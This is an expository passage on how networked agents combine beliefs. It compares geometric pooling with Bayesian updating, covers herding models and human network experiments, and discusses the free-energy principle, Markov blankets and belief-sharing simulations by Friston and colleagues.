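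Matta and colleagues point out that this works only if every combination of observations leads to a different report. When all the observations are equally strong, as in the table, a report of even odds could mean that observation 1 favoured a storm and observation 2 calm, or the reverse. If agents 2 and 3 both report even odds, the first three observations together favour either calm or a storm by 2 to 1, and agent 4 can't tell which. If each observation is right two times out of three, this pair of reports has a probability of 2/9 whether or not a storm is coming, so agent 4 learns nothing about the weather from it. Even perfect reasoning then can't recover the centralised posterior, because the reported beliefs don't contain enough information.

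Agent 4 also needs to know the other agents' likelihoods, but agents in these models usually know only their own. Each agent in the example speaks once, whereas in most social learning models all the agents update and announce at the same time in every round.

### The network's odds are a root of the central learner's

The gap between 3.2 and 16 has a general counterpart when evidence keeps arriving. A central learner who sees everything adds up all the evidence, so after $n$ rounds its log ratio is $\sum_t\sum_j z_{j,t}$, where $z_{j,t}$ is again the evidence in agent $j$'s observation in round $t$. In a network that uses the combined update, agent $j$'s evidence eventually counts with weight $v_j$. If all $N$ agents have equal influence, $v_j = 1/N$ and

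$$r_{i,n} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j} z_{j,t} + \text{a bounded error},$$

where the error comes from recent observations that have not yet spread. The network therefore learns at $1/N$ of the central learner's rate, and its odds are roughly the $N$th root of the central learner's. If a central learner with the data of three equally influential forecasters would give odds of a million to one, each forecaster gives about a hundred to one. With all three barometers, the central learner needs just over four rounds to reduce its belief in calm weather to one in a thousand, compared with about 13 for the forecasters.

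If each agent raises its likelihoods to the power $N$, as Paritosh and colleagues' agents do, every $z_{j,t}$ is multiplied by $N$ and the agents again learn at the central learner's rate. If influence is unequal, agent $j$ needs the power $1/v_j$ instead. With the original weights, this is 2 for Ben and 4 for Ana and Chloe. In both cases, agents must know something about the whole network, and they still overweight their newest readings in the short run.

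Dividing a log ratio by $N$ does not change its sign, so agents who start undecided and have equal influence favour the same hypothesis as the central learner, unless the total evidence is so evenly balanced that recent readings determine which hypothesis is ahead. If all the agents have the same kind of instrument and the strength of any one observation is bounded, the probability that an agent favours the wrong hypothesis falls $N$ times as fast as for an agent working alone, although its *belief* in that hypothesis falls no faster. Pooling agents are therefore underconfident, but in the long run they choose about as well as the central learner. Their underconfidence delays decisions that require a set level of certainty. A harbour master who closes the port only at 99% certainty of a storm would wait about nine rounds for the three forecasters and three for the central learner.

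How fast a network learns also depends on which agents receive which information, while a central learner's speed does not. Molavi and colleagues show that when agents' instruments differ in overall quality, learning is fastest if the most influential agents have the best instruments. If every agent has some evidence that nobody else can supply, learning is faster when the least influential agents have the best instruments.

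Suppose two agents have centralities of 2/3 and 1/3, and each can rule out a different one of two false hypotheses. One agent's evidence accumulates at 2 per round and the other's at 1. If the agent with the stronger evidence is also the more influential, the network rules out one hypothesis at a rate of 4/3 and the other at only 1/3. If the agents swap positions, both rates are 2/3, and the network rules out both hypotheses sooner. A central learner would take the same time in both cases.

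### The cost of exact reasoning

In the model that Hazła and colleagues study, each agent receives one private signal at the start and then repeatedly announces either its full belief or its best guess. The first exchange is simple because each neighbour's announcement reflects only that neighbour's own signal, so an agent can add the log ratios. From the next exchange on, the announcements contain overlapping information, and each agent must reason about others it has never heard from.

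Hazła and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, whether agents announce beliefs or guesses. An efficient method that always solved it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient solution. When agents announce guesses, the problem is already NP-hard at an agent's third announcement, even if each signal has only two possible values.

The proof for guesses starts from a hard problem about vertex covers, which are sets of points that touch every link in a graph. It is NP-hard to tell graphs with a cover of at most 85% of their points from graphs where every cover needs at least 99.9%. Hazła and colleagues turn any such graph into a social network in which one agent should be almost certain of one hypothesis if a small cover exists, and almost certain of the other if it doesn't. Even a rough estimate of that agent's belief would therefore be enough to solve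 the graph problem, so approximating the belief is hard too.

These are worst-case results. Hazła and colleagues do not suggest that such networks are common, and they identify other networks where the computation is manageable. One example is a transitive network, in which an agent hears directly from everyone its neighbours hear from. If agent 4 could also hear agent 1's report of 2, it could divide the product of the two larger reports by that report once and get 4 × 4 × 2 / 2 = 16.

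The general method they describe for other networks is to list every possible combination of signals and cross out those that conflict with what the agent has heard. When agents 2 and 3 both reported even odds, this left two of the eight combinations of the first three observations. With 50 agents and two-valued signals, the list starts with about $10^{15}$ combinations. A pooling agent computes only one power and one multiplication per neighbour for each hypothesis, and it can discard each message after using it.

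### Agreement and herding

Bayesian agents who can do these calculations must eventually agree, at least in pairs, if they start with the same prior and share their beliefs. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents with the same prior have equal posteriors if those posteriors are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on). In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two agents with the same prior reach agreement in a finite number of steps by taking turns announcing their posteriors.

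The theorem guarantees that the agents will agree, but they may do so without using all their evidence. In the earlier example, two agents have coins that always match under one hypothesis and always differ under the other. Both announce 0.5, so they agree at once and learn nothing more, however rational they are.

Pooling agents also come to agree, but for a different reason. Suppose Ben's private evidence has taken him from 0.5 to 0.9, Ana has no evidence, and no more will arrive. If Ana is Bayesian and knows all this, she adopts 0.9 as soon as Ben announces it and ignores any repetition. If they instead pool geometrically, each giving the other's belief a weight of 1/4, Ana moves to 0.63, then 0.70, then 0.72, and approaches 0.75. Ben's later announcements contain nothing new, but they keep moving her in a direction she could have predicted. A Bayesian's belief can't drift predictably,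 because she would already have taken the expected change into account. Pooling also lowers Ben's belief from 0.9 towards 0.75, because he gives weight to Ana's belief even though she has no evidence.

Rational agents do much worse if they see only what others choose. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published the classic herding models in 1992. In these models, agents act once each, in sequence, and see earlier agents' choices but not their beliefs. Suppose private signals are right two times out of three, and an agent whose evidence is balanced follows its own signal. If the first two agents both choose "storm", the third infers two storm signals, which give odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a storm. A calm signal of its own would only reduce the odds to 2 to 1, so it chooses "storm" regardless. Its choice then reveals nothing about its signal, and everyone after it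 is in the same position. If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel and the process starts again. The herd ends up wrong with probability 1/5, no matter how many agents join it. If the third agent had announced its belief instead, the fourth could have worked out the third agent's signal.

Later models give agents new evidence in every period, so a herd can't last forever. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, study fully rational agents who repeatedly observe their neighbours' choices. All of them learn the truth, but their speed has a limit that does not depend on the network's size or shape. If each signal is right 90% of the time, no network learns more than ten times as fast as one agent alone. A thousand agents who shared their signals would learn a thousand times as fast, so a network of that size wastes at least 99% of its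 information. This happens because, as in a herd, agents would stop relying on their own signals if choices became very informative, and their choices would then stop conveying new information.

In the long run, a thousand pooling agents with equal influence reduce their chance of a wrong choice a thousand times as fast as a lone agent, though a poorly connected network may take a long time to reach that rate. Agents who use a crude rule but exchange detailed messages can therefore outperform fully Bayesian agents who see only each other's choices.

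Rational agents can learn slowly even from detailed messages, however. Huang and colleagues describe a model by Dasaratha and He in which each generation sees the exact beliefs of some members of the previous one. Learning is slow in large networks because those members had predecessors in common, and nobody can fully separate the shared evidence from the new.

Naive agents do even worse when each acts only once. According to *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), repeated averaging and rational learning often have similar long-run outcomes, but when naive agents act one after another, the earliest have too much influence, and the society can settle on the wrong answer or remain divided.

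### What people do

The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) considers simple rules of thumb often more interesting to study when people interact repeatedly, because the assumption of rationality is less plausible in such settings. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) tested that assumption in experiments with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City.

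Participants worked in groups of seven at separate stations, and each saw a map of the network and their position in it. One of two bags was chosen at random, one with five yellow balls and two blue and the other with the colours reversed. Each participant received one private signal about the bag, which was right with probability 5/7, and guessed which bag it was. They then saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average. They could look back at every guess they had seen, so the task did not depend on memory. Villagers earned 100 rupees for a correct guess in a randomly chosen round, on top of a 20-rupee fee, together just under a day's wage.

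Participants could only share guesses, so in this experiment DeGroot's rule means following the majority of the guesses one sees. The rule predicts that some groups will get stuck on a wrong guess. This can happen in a "clan", a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. If all its members follow the majority and agree on a wrong guess, each of them will always see a majority for it and never switch. The table shows how often participants behaved in four ways that a group of Bayesians, all known to be Bayesian, never would.

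| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan kept a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A participant failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything they saw and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A participant could work out the majority signal but still changed their guess as DeGroot's rule predicts | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| A participant responded to a neighbour who saw nothing they did not | 93.1% | 61.4% |

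Chandrasekhar and colleagues then fitted a model in which some people are Bayesian, the rest follow the majority, and the Bayesians know the proportions. The best-fitting share of Bayesians was 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students. The standard errors were 13 and 18 percentage points, so the data are compatible with none of the villagers being Bayesian, and with anywhere from about 14% to 86% of the students being Bayesian.

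The Bayesian standard is also hard for researchers to compute. The Bayesian agents in Chandrasekhar and colleagues' model assume that nobody makes mistakes, although participants departed from the model's prediction about 13% of the time. Allowing for mistakes would have been more realistic, but the researchers estimated that the computation, which takes 4.5 hours for three agents, would take 377 million years for seven.

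Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, corrected the rule for when a Bayesian should copy a neighbour. They proved that the neighbour must not only see everything the agent sees but also be better informed than all the agent's other neighbours, because otherwise news may reach the agent and the neighbour at the same time. The correction changes the prediction for one position in one of the three networks but not the estimates.

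A later, larger laboratory test by the same three researchers, *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026), casts doubt on the idea of a mixture. It used seven networks of 18 people and signals that were right 70% of the time. First guesses matched the private signal in more than 92% of cases, but later behaviour fitted neither model. Participants in the minority among their neighbours tended to keep their own guess, although both models predict that they should switch. They also copied better-informed neighbours more rarely than those neighbours' own stubbornness would justify. The fit stayed poor when the researchers added random mistakes to the Bayesian model, gave people extra weight on themselves in DeGroot's rule, or mixed the two types. The 10% and 50% are therefore better read as measures of how closely each group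 resembled Bayesians than as the share of its members who were Bayesian.

Agranov and colleagues improved learning in one treatment by removing information. In their network, nine people all saw one another's guesses, and nine more saw only the guesses of one member of that group. The treatment gave this central person no private signal, and everyone was told so. In the original sessions, central people who started in the minority had made errors in combining the others' guesses, and more than 70% of these errors disappeared. Other participants also became more willing to copy the central person, who no longer had a guess of their own to defend.

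Network size also seems to matter. Agranov and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv with three-person networks, where a Bayesian model with random errors fits well. *Learning in Networks* reports on three much larger networks, where the patterns were consistent with DeGroot's rule. Of these, the network with a few highly connected "royals" was the most likely to keep a wrong consensus, and the one divided into communities was the most likely to remain split.

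People also seem to have trouble with shared sources. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), 260 groups guessed in sequence, and each person saw some of the earlier guesses. In sparse networks, the last eight people were 12.6% more accurate than people who could see nobody. In dense networks, where people saw more guesses, the gain was only 5.7%. Seeing more guesses should help people who can allow for the overlap, but otherwise it makes double counting worse.

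People come closer to Bayes' rule when their sources' information does not overlap. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), participants combined guesses from several peers, and their average beliefs were close to the Bayesian answer, given how accurate they thought those peers were. The main mistake, which most participants made, was not realising that people with higher incentives would be better informed. *A Comment on "Learning from Aggregated Opinion"* describes three online experiments by Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths on how people respond to a summary of others' opinions. A Bayesian model predicted belief changes best overall, ahead of multiplicative pooling and another rule of thumb, though a simple rule described many individuals better.

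None of this tests whether the free-energy rule describes people. The network experiments gave each participant one signal at the start, so they don't show how people merge opinions while new evidence arrives. The experiments in which people exchanged only two-valued guesses also can't distinguish geometric from arithmetic pooling, because both rules favour the majority's guess if every guess stands for the same degree of confidence and all the weights are equal. The experiments do suggest that fixed weights are too rigid for people, who trust a neighbour more when they can see why that neighbour should be right.

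### In what sense the rule is Bayesian

Once an agent has its pooled prior $g_i$, the free-energy rule gives the same posterior as Bayes' rule. But the pooling step has no likelihood for a neighbour's announcement. Suppose Ben says 0.9. A Bayesian would respond very differently if he had read a hundred instruments that nobody else has seen than if he were repeating what Ana told him yesterday, but pooling gives Ana the same new prior in both cases.

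Molavi and colleagues argue that geometric pooling departs from Bayesian reasoning only through imperfect recall, but their argument does not cover the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Their axioms lead to a weighted sum of log odds and leave the total weight open, so multiplying the odds, with a weight of 1 on each, satisfies them too. The weights sum to 1 only under unanimity, which a Bayesian violates whenever neighbours who agree have separate evidence, like the two forecasters at 0.73 who should both move to 0.88. Unanimity is therefore a second departure from Bayes' rule, and it is the one that makes geometric pooling cautious.

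The pooled belief is also not an approximate posterior in the sense of variational inference, where the error comes from restricting beliefs to a family $\mathcal{Q}$. In the four-agent example, the beliefs are unrestricted, but the pool still gives odds of 3.2 instead of 16. A better optimiser or a richer family would not correct the odds, because the missing information is about where the reports came from.

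Anyone with that information can correct the result. If three equally influential forecasters with separate instruments have agreed on 0.9, their combined evidence gives odds of about $9^3 = 729$ to 1, or a probability of 0.999. But if all three have been reading the same barometer, 0.9 is already right.

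## What the free-energy principle claims, and how the learning rule differs

Agents that follow the learning rule minimise free energy because someone designed them to. The free-energy principle is the much broader claim that any system that maintains a stable boundary can be described as minimising the variational free energy of its sensory states (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025, *As One and Many*). The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain. He and his colleagues have since extended it to cells, whole organisms and, in principle, anything that keeps its form over time.

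### From a boundary to a belief

The usual argument starts from physics. De Vries sets it out with three assumptions:

1. A system and its surroundings change under fixed forces plus random noise.
2. Together they are in a steady state, meaning that the probability of finding them in any given configuration stays the same over time. A living cell, for example, keeps its chemistry within a narrow range.
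3. The system has a boundary, and for anyone who knows the state of the boundary, the outside contains no further information about the inside.

A boundary of this kind is called a Markov blanket, a term from Judea Pearl's 1980s work on networks of variables. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) gives as examples a cell's membrane and the sensory receptors and muscles around a nervous system. The blanket consists of sensory states $x$, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states $u$, through which the inside affects the outside. The internal states are written $s$, and the external states, which the system would need to know about, are written $\theta$.

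Noise keeps pushing the system towards improbable states, so in a steady state the forces must push it back. Apart from noise and a circulating motion that leaves the probabilities unchanged, the internal and active states therefore follow

$$\text{rate of change of }(s,u)\;\propto\;\nabla_{s,u}\,\log p(s,u,x),$$

where $p$ is the steady-state distribution. They move towards more probable, and so less surprising, states.

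Beliefs enter only in a further step, which assigns each internal state $s$ a belief $q_s(\theta)$ about the outside. The free energy of that belief is, as before, its divergence from the posterior $p(\theta|x,u)$ plus the surprise $-\log p(x,u)$. The equations of motion already describe the dynamics completely, and De Vries concedes that this step is "not forced by the dynamics themselves".

The step requires so little that it works even for a stone, which only conducts heat. We measure the temperatures of the air, the stone's surface and its core in standard deviations from their averages. We assume that all three are Gaussian, that the surface has a correlation of 0.8 with the air and 0.5 with the core, and that the surface is a Markov blanket between them. When the surface is one unit warmer than usual, the air is on average 0.8 units warmer and the core 0.5. We can therefore read a core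 temperature of $s$ as a belief that the air temperature has mean $1.6s$ and variance 0.36. At $s = 0.5$, the average core temperature for this surface temperature, the belief is exactly the posterior of a Bayesian who knows the surface temperature.

*On Bayesian mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) is worded with such cases in mind. It describes systems that "look as if" they are estimating the causes of their sensory states, and it uses "belief" to mean only a probability distribution.

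### Choosing actions

Active inference applies the principle to perception, learning and action. An agent can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs, but only down to the surprise of what it has observed. It can also act to influence what it observes next. Its generative model includes a distribution $\text{pref}(x)$ that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. Waade and colleagues note that this distribution usually stays fixed, so the agent can make its observations match it only by acting.

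Future observations are unknown, so the agent scores each course of action $u$ by its expected free energy. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Federated inference and belief sharing*, split this into an expected cost and an expected information gain:

$$G(u) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{x|u}[\log \text{pref}(x)]}_{\text{expected cost}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x|u}\big[D\big(q(\theta|x,u)\,\|\,q(\theta|u)\big)\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}.$$

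The gain is the average divergence of the belief the agent would have after the observation from the belief it would have before it. If the agent is also unsure of its likelihoods, a second gain rewards learning about them.

Suppose Ana assigns a probability of 0.5 to a storm. She can read the barometer indoors or walk to the end of the pier, where the sky will show her for certain whether a storm is coming. On the pier, there is an even chance that spray will soak her, whether or not a storm is coming. She has no preference about the weather itself. The table compares two levels of dislike for getting wet.

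| Preference for dry over wet | Action | Expected cost | Information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | Barometer | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| 9 to 1 | Pier | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 3 to 2 | Barometer | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 3 to 2 | Pier | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The barometer has the lower score if the dislike is strong, and the pier does if it is mild. Friston and colleagues' agents give each course of action a prior probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, so with the mild dislike Ana would give the pier a probability of 0.59. If she were already 99% sure of a storm, she could learn at most 0.06 nats from the pier, and even the mild dislike would make the barometer the better choice.

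De Vries divides $G$ differently, into risk (how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones) and ambiguity (how uncertain the observations would remain if the state were known). He argues that planning needs no new principle, because minimising an ordinary variational free energy leads to the same scores if the generative model contains extra priors that favour informative states and flexible plans. The agent's curiosity therefore comes from priors the modeller chose for that purpose. De Vries also considers the engineering case for active inference largely unvalidated, since most of the evidence comes from small experiments.

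### Where the learning rule stands

The learning rule uses the same functional, but a designer chooses the hypotheses, the likelihoods, the weights and the family $\mathcal{Q}$, and the agents then minimise the functional. They have no actions to choose, because nothing they do affects what they observe. A designer could put a pooled belief into $G$ and let Ana use $G$ to choose her instruments, but this would be an addition to the rule.

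The rule's success is therefore not evidence for the principle. The convergence theorems would hold even if no organism had ever minimised a free energy, just as a navigation app can find the shortest route whether or not drivers tend to take it.

Doubts about the free-energy principle don't affect the learning rule either, because the rule's proofs assume neither a steady state nor a Markov blanket. Even if Friston were wrong about cells, Ana would still move from pooled odds of 3 to odds of 8 after a falling reading.

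Waade and colleagues point out that researchers can also use active inference as a model of behaviour regardless of the principle, and a roboticist might minimise $G$ simply because the robot then performs well. De Vries describes two routes to active inference, one from the physics of systems that persist and one from probability theory. The learning rule needs only the part of the second route up to variational inference.

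### Whether anything could refute the principle

If one can describe every persisting system as minimising free energy, it is hard to say what observation would count against the principle. In an invented dialogue in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, a critic objects that the idea loses its empirical content if everything is doing Bayesian inference, and a theorist answers that universality is no drawback. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), Friston has said that the principle is a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal.

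Ramstead and colleagues develop this reply with a comparison to physics. The principle of stationary action, also called Hamilton's principle, states that a moving body takes a path along which a certain total, calculated from its energies, is stationary. Physicists use the principle to derive equations of motion for particular systems, and test those equations rather than the principle by itself. Ramstead and colleagues want the free-energy principle to have the same role, starting from a stipulated definition of a "thing". *Forced Friends* disputes the comparison and complains that although such claims are common, few people have explained how the two principles are related.

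The reply protects the principle from refutation, since no experiment can refute a theorem. But the principle alone then yields no predictions about a particular animal. Predictions come from the generative model that a researcher adds, and if they fail, the researcher can change the model. Experiments can still test whether real systems meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Whether the boundaries are real

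Most of the dispute about those assumptions concerns Markov blankets. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, distinguishes two uses of the term. A "Pearl blanket" is a set of variables in a statistical model that makes two other sets independent. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism. Writers on the free-energy principle have used blankets to argue about where the mind ends, what counts as alive, and even whether the Earth regulates itself like an organism. The paper argues that the mathematics of Pearl blankets is sound but settles none of these questions, and that conclusions drawn from Friston blankets depend on metaphysical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

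Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both are simply Markov blankets, one in static statistics and the other in systems that change over time. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number among the whole numbers and the real numbers but has different properties in each. He also says that scientists can treat all their models as useful fictions, in which case a blanket is a tool for modelling an organism's boundary. This reply seems to accept the first half of the dilemma, because scientists can't use a fiction to determine where a mind really ends. Within the realist view, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish between treating a blanket as literally a boundary in the world and treating it as only a useful approximation of one.

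Early work on the principle assumed that the required independence arises naturally when inside and outside have no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions this for two standard physical models. In the stone example, the core touches only the surface, but it may still be warm from the afternoon. Its temperature can therefore provide information about the air that the surface's present temperature does not.

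*One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers with the mathematical result that the probability of finding a blanket between a system's parts approaches 1 as the system gains dimensions. These blankets are "soft", meaning that they need not seal off the inside completely. Flames are another difficult case, since their edges move and matter constantly passes through them. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, respond with blankets that can move and change over time.

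Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the independence condition in a simulation of two reacting chemicals. Round spots form, grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die, so they look like good candidates for having blankets. Pearson measured how strongly the concentration inside a spot depends on the concentration just outside, using a divergence that is zero if the two are independent. The divergence was 0.075 without any information about the boundary. Taking account of the concentrations on the boundary lowered it only to 0.061, and taking account of the flow across the boundary raised it to 0.130. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If we know that the inside is 3 units higher than the outside, learning that the inside is at 10 tells us that the outside is at 7.

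With a thicker boundary, a band of the surroundings about as wide as the spot's radius, the inside was almost independent of everything measured beyond the band. But empty patches of the same size showed the same independence with a thinner band. Chemicals that spread only locally produce this independence everywhere, so it doesn't distinguish a spot from the space between spots. The result from *One person's modus ponens* has a similar weakness as a defence, because if nearly every large system has a soft blanket, we learn little about a system from knowing that it has one.

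Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, almost exactly in step with a simple measure of how unusual the spot's shape was. The simulation's equations contain only reaction and diffusion, so this pattern does not show that anything is making inferences. These results don't refute the principle, because the simulation lacks the noise that the principle assumes, and because Pearson compared average concentrations at single moments, whereas a blanket may need to include the history of the boundary.

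### Low free energy with a poor model

An agent can have a low free energy even if its model is wrong. Suppose Ana's barometer has jammed and always shows steady pressure. She expects steady readings 70% of the time in calm weather, so she soon becomes certain of calm, and her free energy settles at $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$ per reading. With a working barometer before a storm, she would correctly become certain of the storm, but her free energy would be higher, averaging 0.50.

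*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) accepts that a generative model is only as good as the performance it allows. Active inference can correct a poor model by choosing among several models or by adding or removing variables in the current one. An agent whose preferences are part of its model should also notice a serious mistake, because a flooded office would greatly surprise someone who expects to stay dry. This answers the objection only if the warning arrives in time. Until then, Ana could lower her free energy further without learning anything about the weather, by adopting a model in which the barometer nearly always shows steady pressure.

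The remedies do not require the model to copy the world. The same paper formally describes how a model and an environment with different structures can produce the same observations over time. Matching observations are enough for good prediction, but they do not help an agent whose instruments never detect what matters.

This objection, unlike the disputes about blankets and falsifiability, applies to the learning rule, because it concerns the functional itself. Pooling helps if a neighbour has a working barometer, but not if every barometer in the network has jammed.

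### A test with living neurons

In the best-known experimental test, *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. They gave the cells a task that resembles picking out one voice at a noisy party. Every second, a computer switched two hidden sources on or off at random, and 32 electrodes delivered pulses that mixed the two. Half of these electrodes followed the first source with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, and the other half did the reverse. Each experiment had 100 sessions, each with 256 seconds of stimulation and 244 seconds of rest, and lasted about 14 hours in all.

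In 30 experiments with untreated cells, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second, although the cells received only the mixed pulses. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing the connections between neurons weakened this effect.

To connect the cells with free energy, the researchers used a standard simplified model in which neurons add up weighted inputs and connections change with activity. Earlier work had shown that both processes can be derived from a single cost function, and that this function has the same form as the variational free energy of an agent inferring hidden sources. Neural activity corresponds to the agent's belief about the sources, connection strengths to its beliefs about how the sources produce the pulses, and firing thresholds to the prior.

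The translation led to two predictions. The first was that drugs making neurons more or less excitable would act like a wrong prior. Simulated learners that assigned a prior probability of 0.8 or 0.2 to a source being on, instead of the correct 0.5, failed to separate the sources properly. Cultures treated with either kind of drug also learned poorly.

For the second, Isomura and colleagues fitted their model to the first ten sessions and used free-energy minimisation to predict the other ninety. The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100. The researchers put most weight on this result because they accept that the principle can arguably describe any biological data after the fact.

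*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review, calls the study the most direct evidence yet for Bayesian inference in such cultures. The study is good evidence that the model describes how these cells learn, but weaker evidence for the principle, because the cost function and the free energy are the same function. The equations for activity and connections would make the same predictions even if nobody interpreted them as inference. If those predictions had failed, the natural conclusion would have been that the model of the neurons was wrong. The researchers also estimated the connection strengths by fitting this model to the cells' responses, so the 4% does not come from a direct measurement of the connections. Every session repeated the same sequence of pulses, so the predictions were about how responses to familiar input would change, not about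 responses to new input.

Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, used the same task in 27 experiments on 12 cultures. Free energy again fell over the sessions. Complexity rose, meaning the cells' inferred beliefs moved further from their priors, but accuracy rose more. Their calculation relies on the same translation between neural activity and beliefs, so it can't test that translation independently. In both studies each culture learned alone, with no neighbours' beliefs to merge, and neither study tests the learning rule.

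## Treating a neighbour's message as an observation

Pooling puts Ben's opinion into Ana's prior, whereas active inference puts it into her likelihood. When Ben says "storm", Ana treats his words as an observation, like a fall in her barometer, and considers how probable they would be if a storm were coming and if it were not. A fully Bayesian agent would also consider where Ben got his opinion, which models of belief sharing mostly leave out.

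### A likelihood for words

Friston and colleagues described this mechanism in 2024. Their agents share a generative model of their surroundings, so each hypothesis means the same thing to all of them, and they constantly broadcast their beliefs. A message gives a probability for every possible word, so it also conveys how confident the speaker is, and a vague belief has less influence on listeners.

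The listener interprets the message through another likelihood, $\ell_i(m|\theta)$, the probability of hearing the word $m$ if $\theta$ is true. If Ben's message gives each word the probability $b(m)$, Ana multiplies her belief in each hypothesis by

$$\sum_m b(m)\,\ell_i(m|\theta).$$

Under the free-energy principle, a Markov blanket separates each agent from the others, so whatever Ana learns from Ben must reach her through her senses. The arithmetic would be the same if the agents read each other's beliefs directly, but Friston and colleagues object that they would then no longer be individual agents.

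Suppose Ana's belief is 0.5 and Ben's message states his belief exactly. The table compares an equal-weight geometric pool with two ways she might interpret the message.

| Ben's belief in a storm | Ana takes his words literally | Ana thinks his words are right 80% of the time | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

In the third column, Ben can't move Ana beyond 0.80 however certain he becomes, so he has no veto.

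When Ana treats Ben's messages as observations, her trust in him is part of her model of the world, so she can learn it. In pooling, a designer usually fixes the weights, and Ana can trust Ben more only by trusting someone else less. Ana learns by counting how often she has heard each word while believing each hypothesis, starting every count at 1. If Ben has said "storm" in eight of ten storms, she estimates the probability that he says "storm" during a storm as (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 0.75. If Ben always says "calm" when he means "storm", pooling still counts his message as "calm", but Ana can learn from her counts what he means. However, she checks his words against her own beliefs, so if her barometer has jammed, she may learn to distrust an accurate neighbour.

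In their basic model, Friston and colleagues fix the mapping so that agents take words literally. The factor for each neighbour is then simply that neighbour's belief, and Ana's update minimises

$$D(q\|\pi_i) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \ell_i(x_i|\theta)] - \sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}_q[\log q_j(\theta)],$$

where $\pi_i$ is her own previous belief and the sum covers the neighbours she hears. The result is proportional to $\pi_i\,\ell_i\prod_{j\neq i} q_j$. Every belief has a weight of 1, as in multiplicative pooling, but nobody divides out what the beliefs have in common.

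The difference from the combined objective is easy to see if we split up a neighbour's term:

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q_j(\theta)] = D(q\|q_j) + \text{entropy of } q.$$

Each neighbour adds a divergence, as before, and a penalty on the spread of Ana's belief. The more neighbours she hears from, the more confident she becomes, whether or not they know anything she doesn't.

The only safeguard against double counting is that agents do not hear themselves. This stops Ana from counting her own belief twice within a round, but by the next round Ben's belief includes what she told him, so his message repeats it to her. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that belief sharing is not ordinary Bayesian updating, since agents adopt one another's priors along with the evidence, and they compare the resulting consensus to a "hive mind".

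### Three sentinels and their language

They compare the three agents in their first simulation to birds watching for a predator. The birds sit back to back, and each sees about a third of the horizon. A visitor can be at any of nine positions around them. The birds can't see it move, so they must infer its motion from successive positions. They can tell a friend from a foe only at close range.

In the reported run, the visitor circles clockwise for eight time steps. The first bird sees it immediately and announces its position. The second and third birds don't see it until steps three and five, but they become confident about where it is well before then. If the birds can't communicate, the third has no precise belief until step five. Communication lowers the birds' free energy except on step three, when the first bird does slightly worse, apparently because the others distract it.

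The researchers gave the birds a common language and an accurate model of what they would see, but did not tell them where to look. The birds turned towards the visitor's expected position because looking there was likely to give them the most information.

The second simulation tests whether a newcomer can learn the language. A "child" sees and hears everything its parent does and already understands what it sees, but it starts out treating every word as equally likely to mean anything. After 32 episodes of 16 time steps, its mapping from beliefs to words was almost the same as its parent's. The child then replaced the parent, and the researchers repeated this until children had replaced all three original agents. The language changed little, though the words for distance and for friend or foe became slightly less precise. Each child had to learn what the words meant, but it had the right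 set of hypotheses from the start and only needed to match words to them.

In the third simulation, three agents started without a language. Their mappings were nearly uniform and slightly random, and they watched the same scenes for 512 episodes. By about episode 128 their mappings for position were almost identical, and by the end every position had its own word except 5 and 6, which shared one. The words differed from those in the earlier simulations. Telling nine equally likely positions apart takes $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ nats of information. The agents reached about 2 nats, close to the 2.04 that a perfectly precise language would convey with two positions sharing a word.

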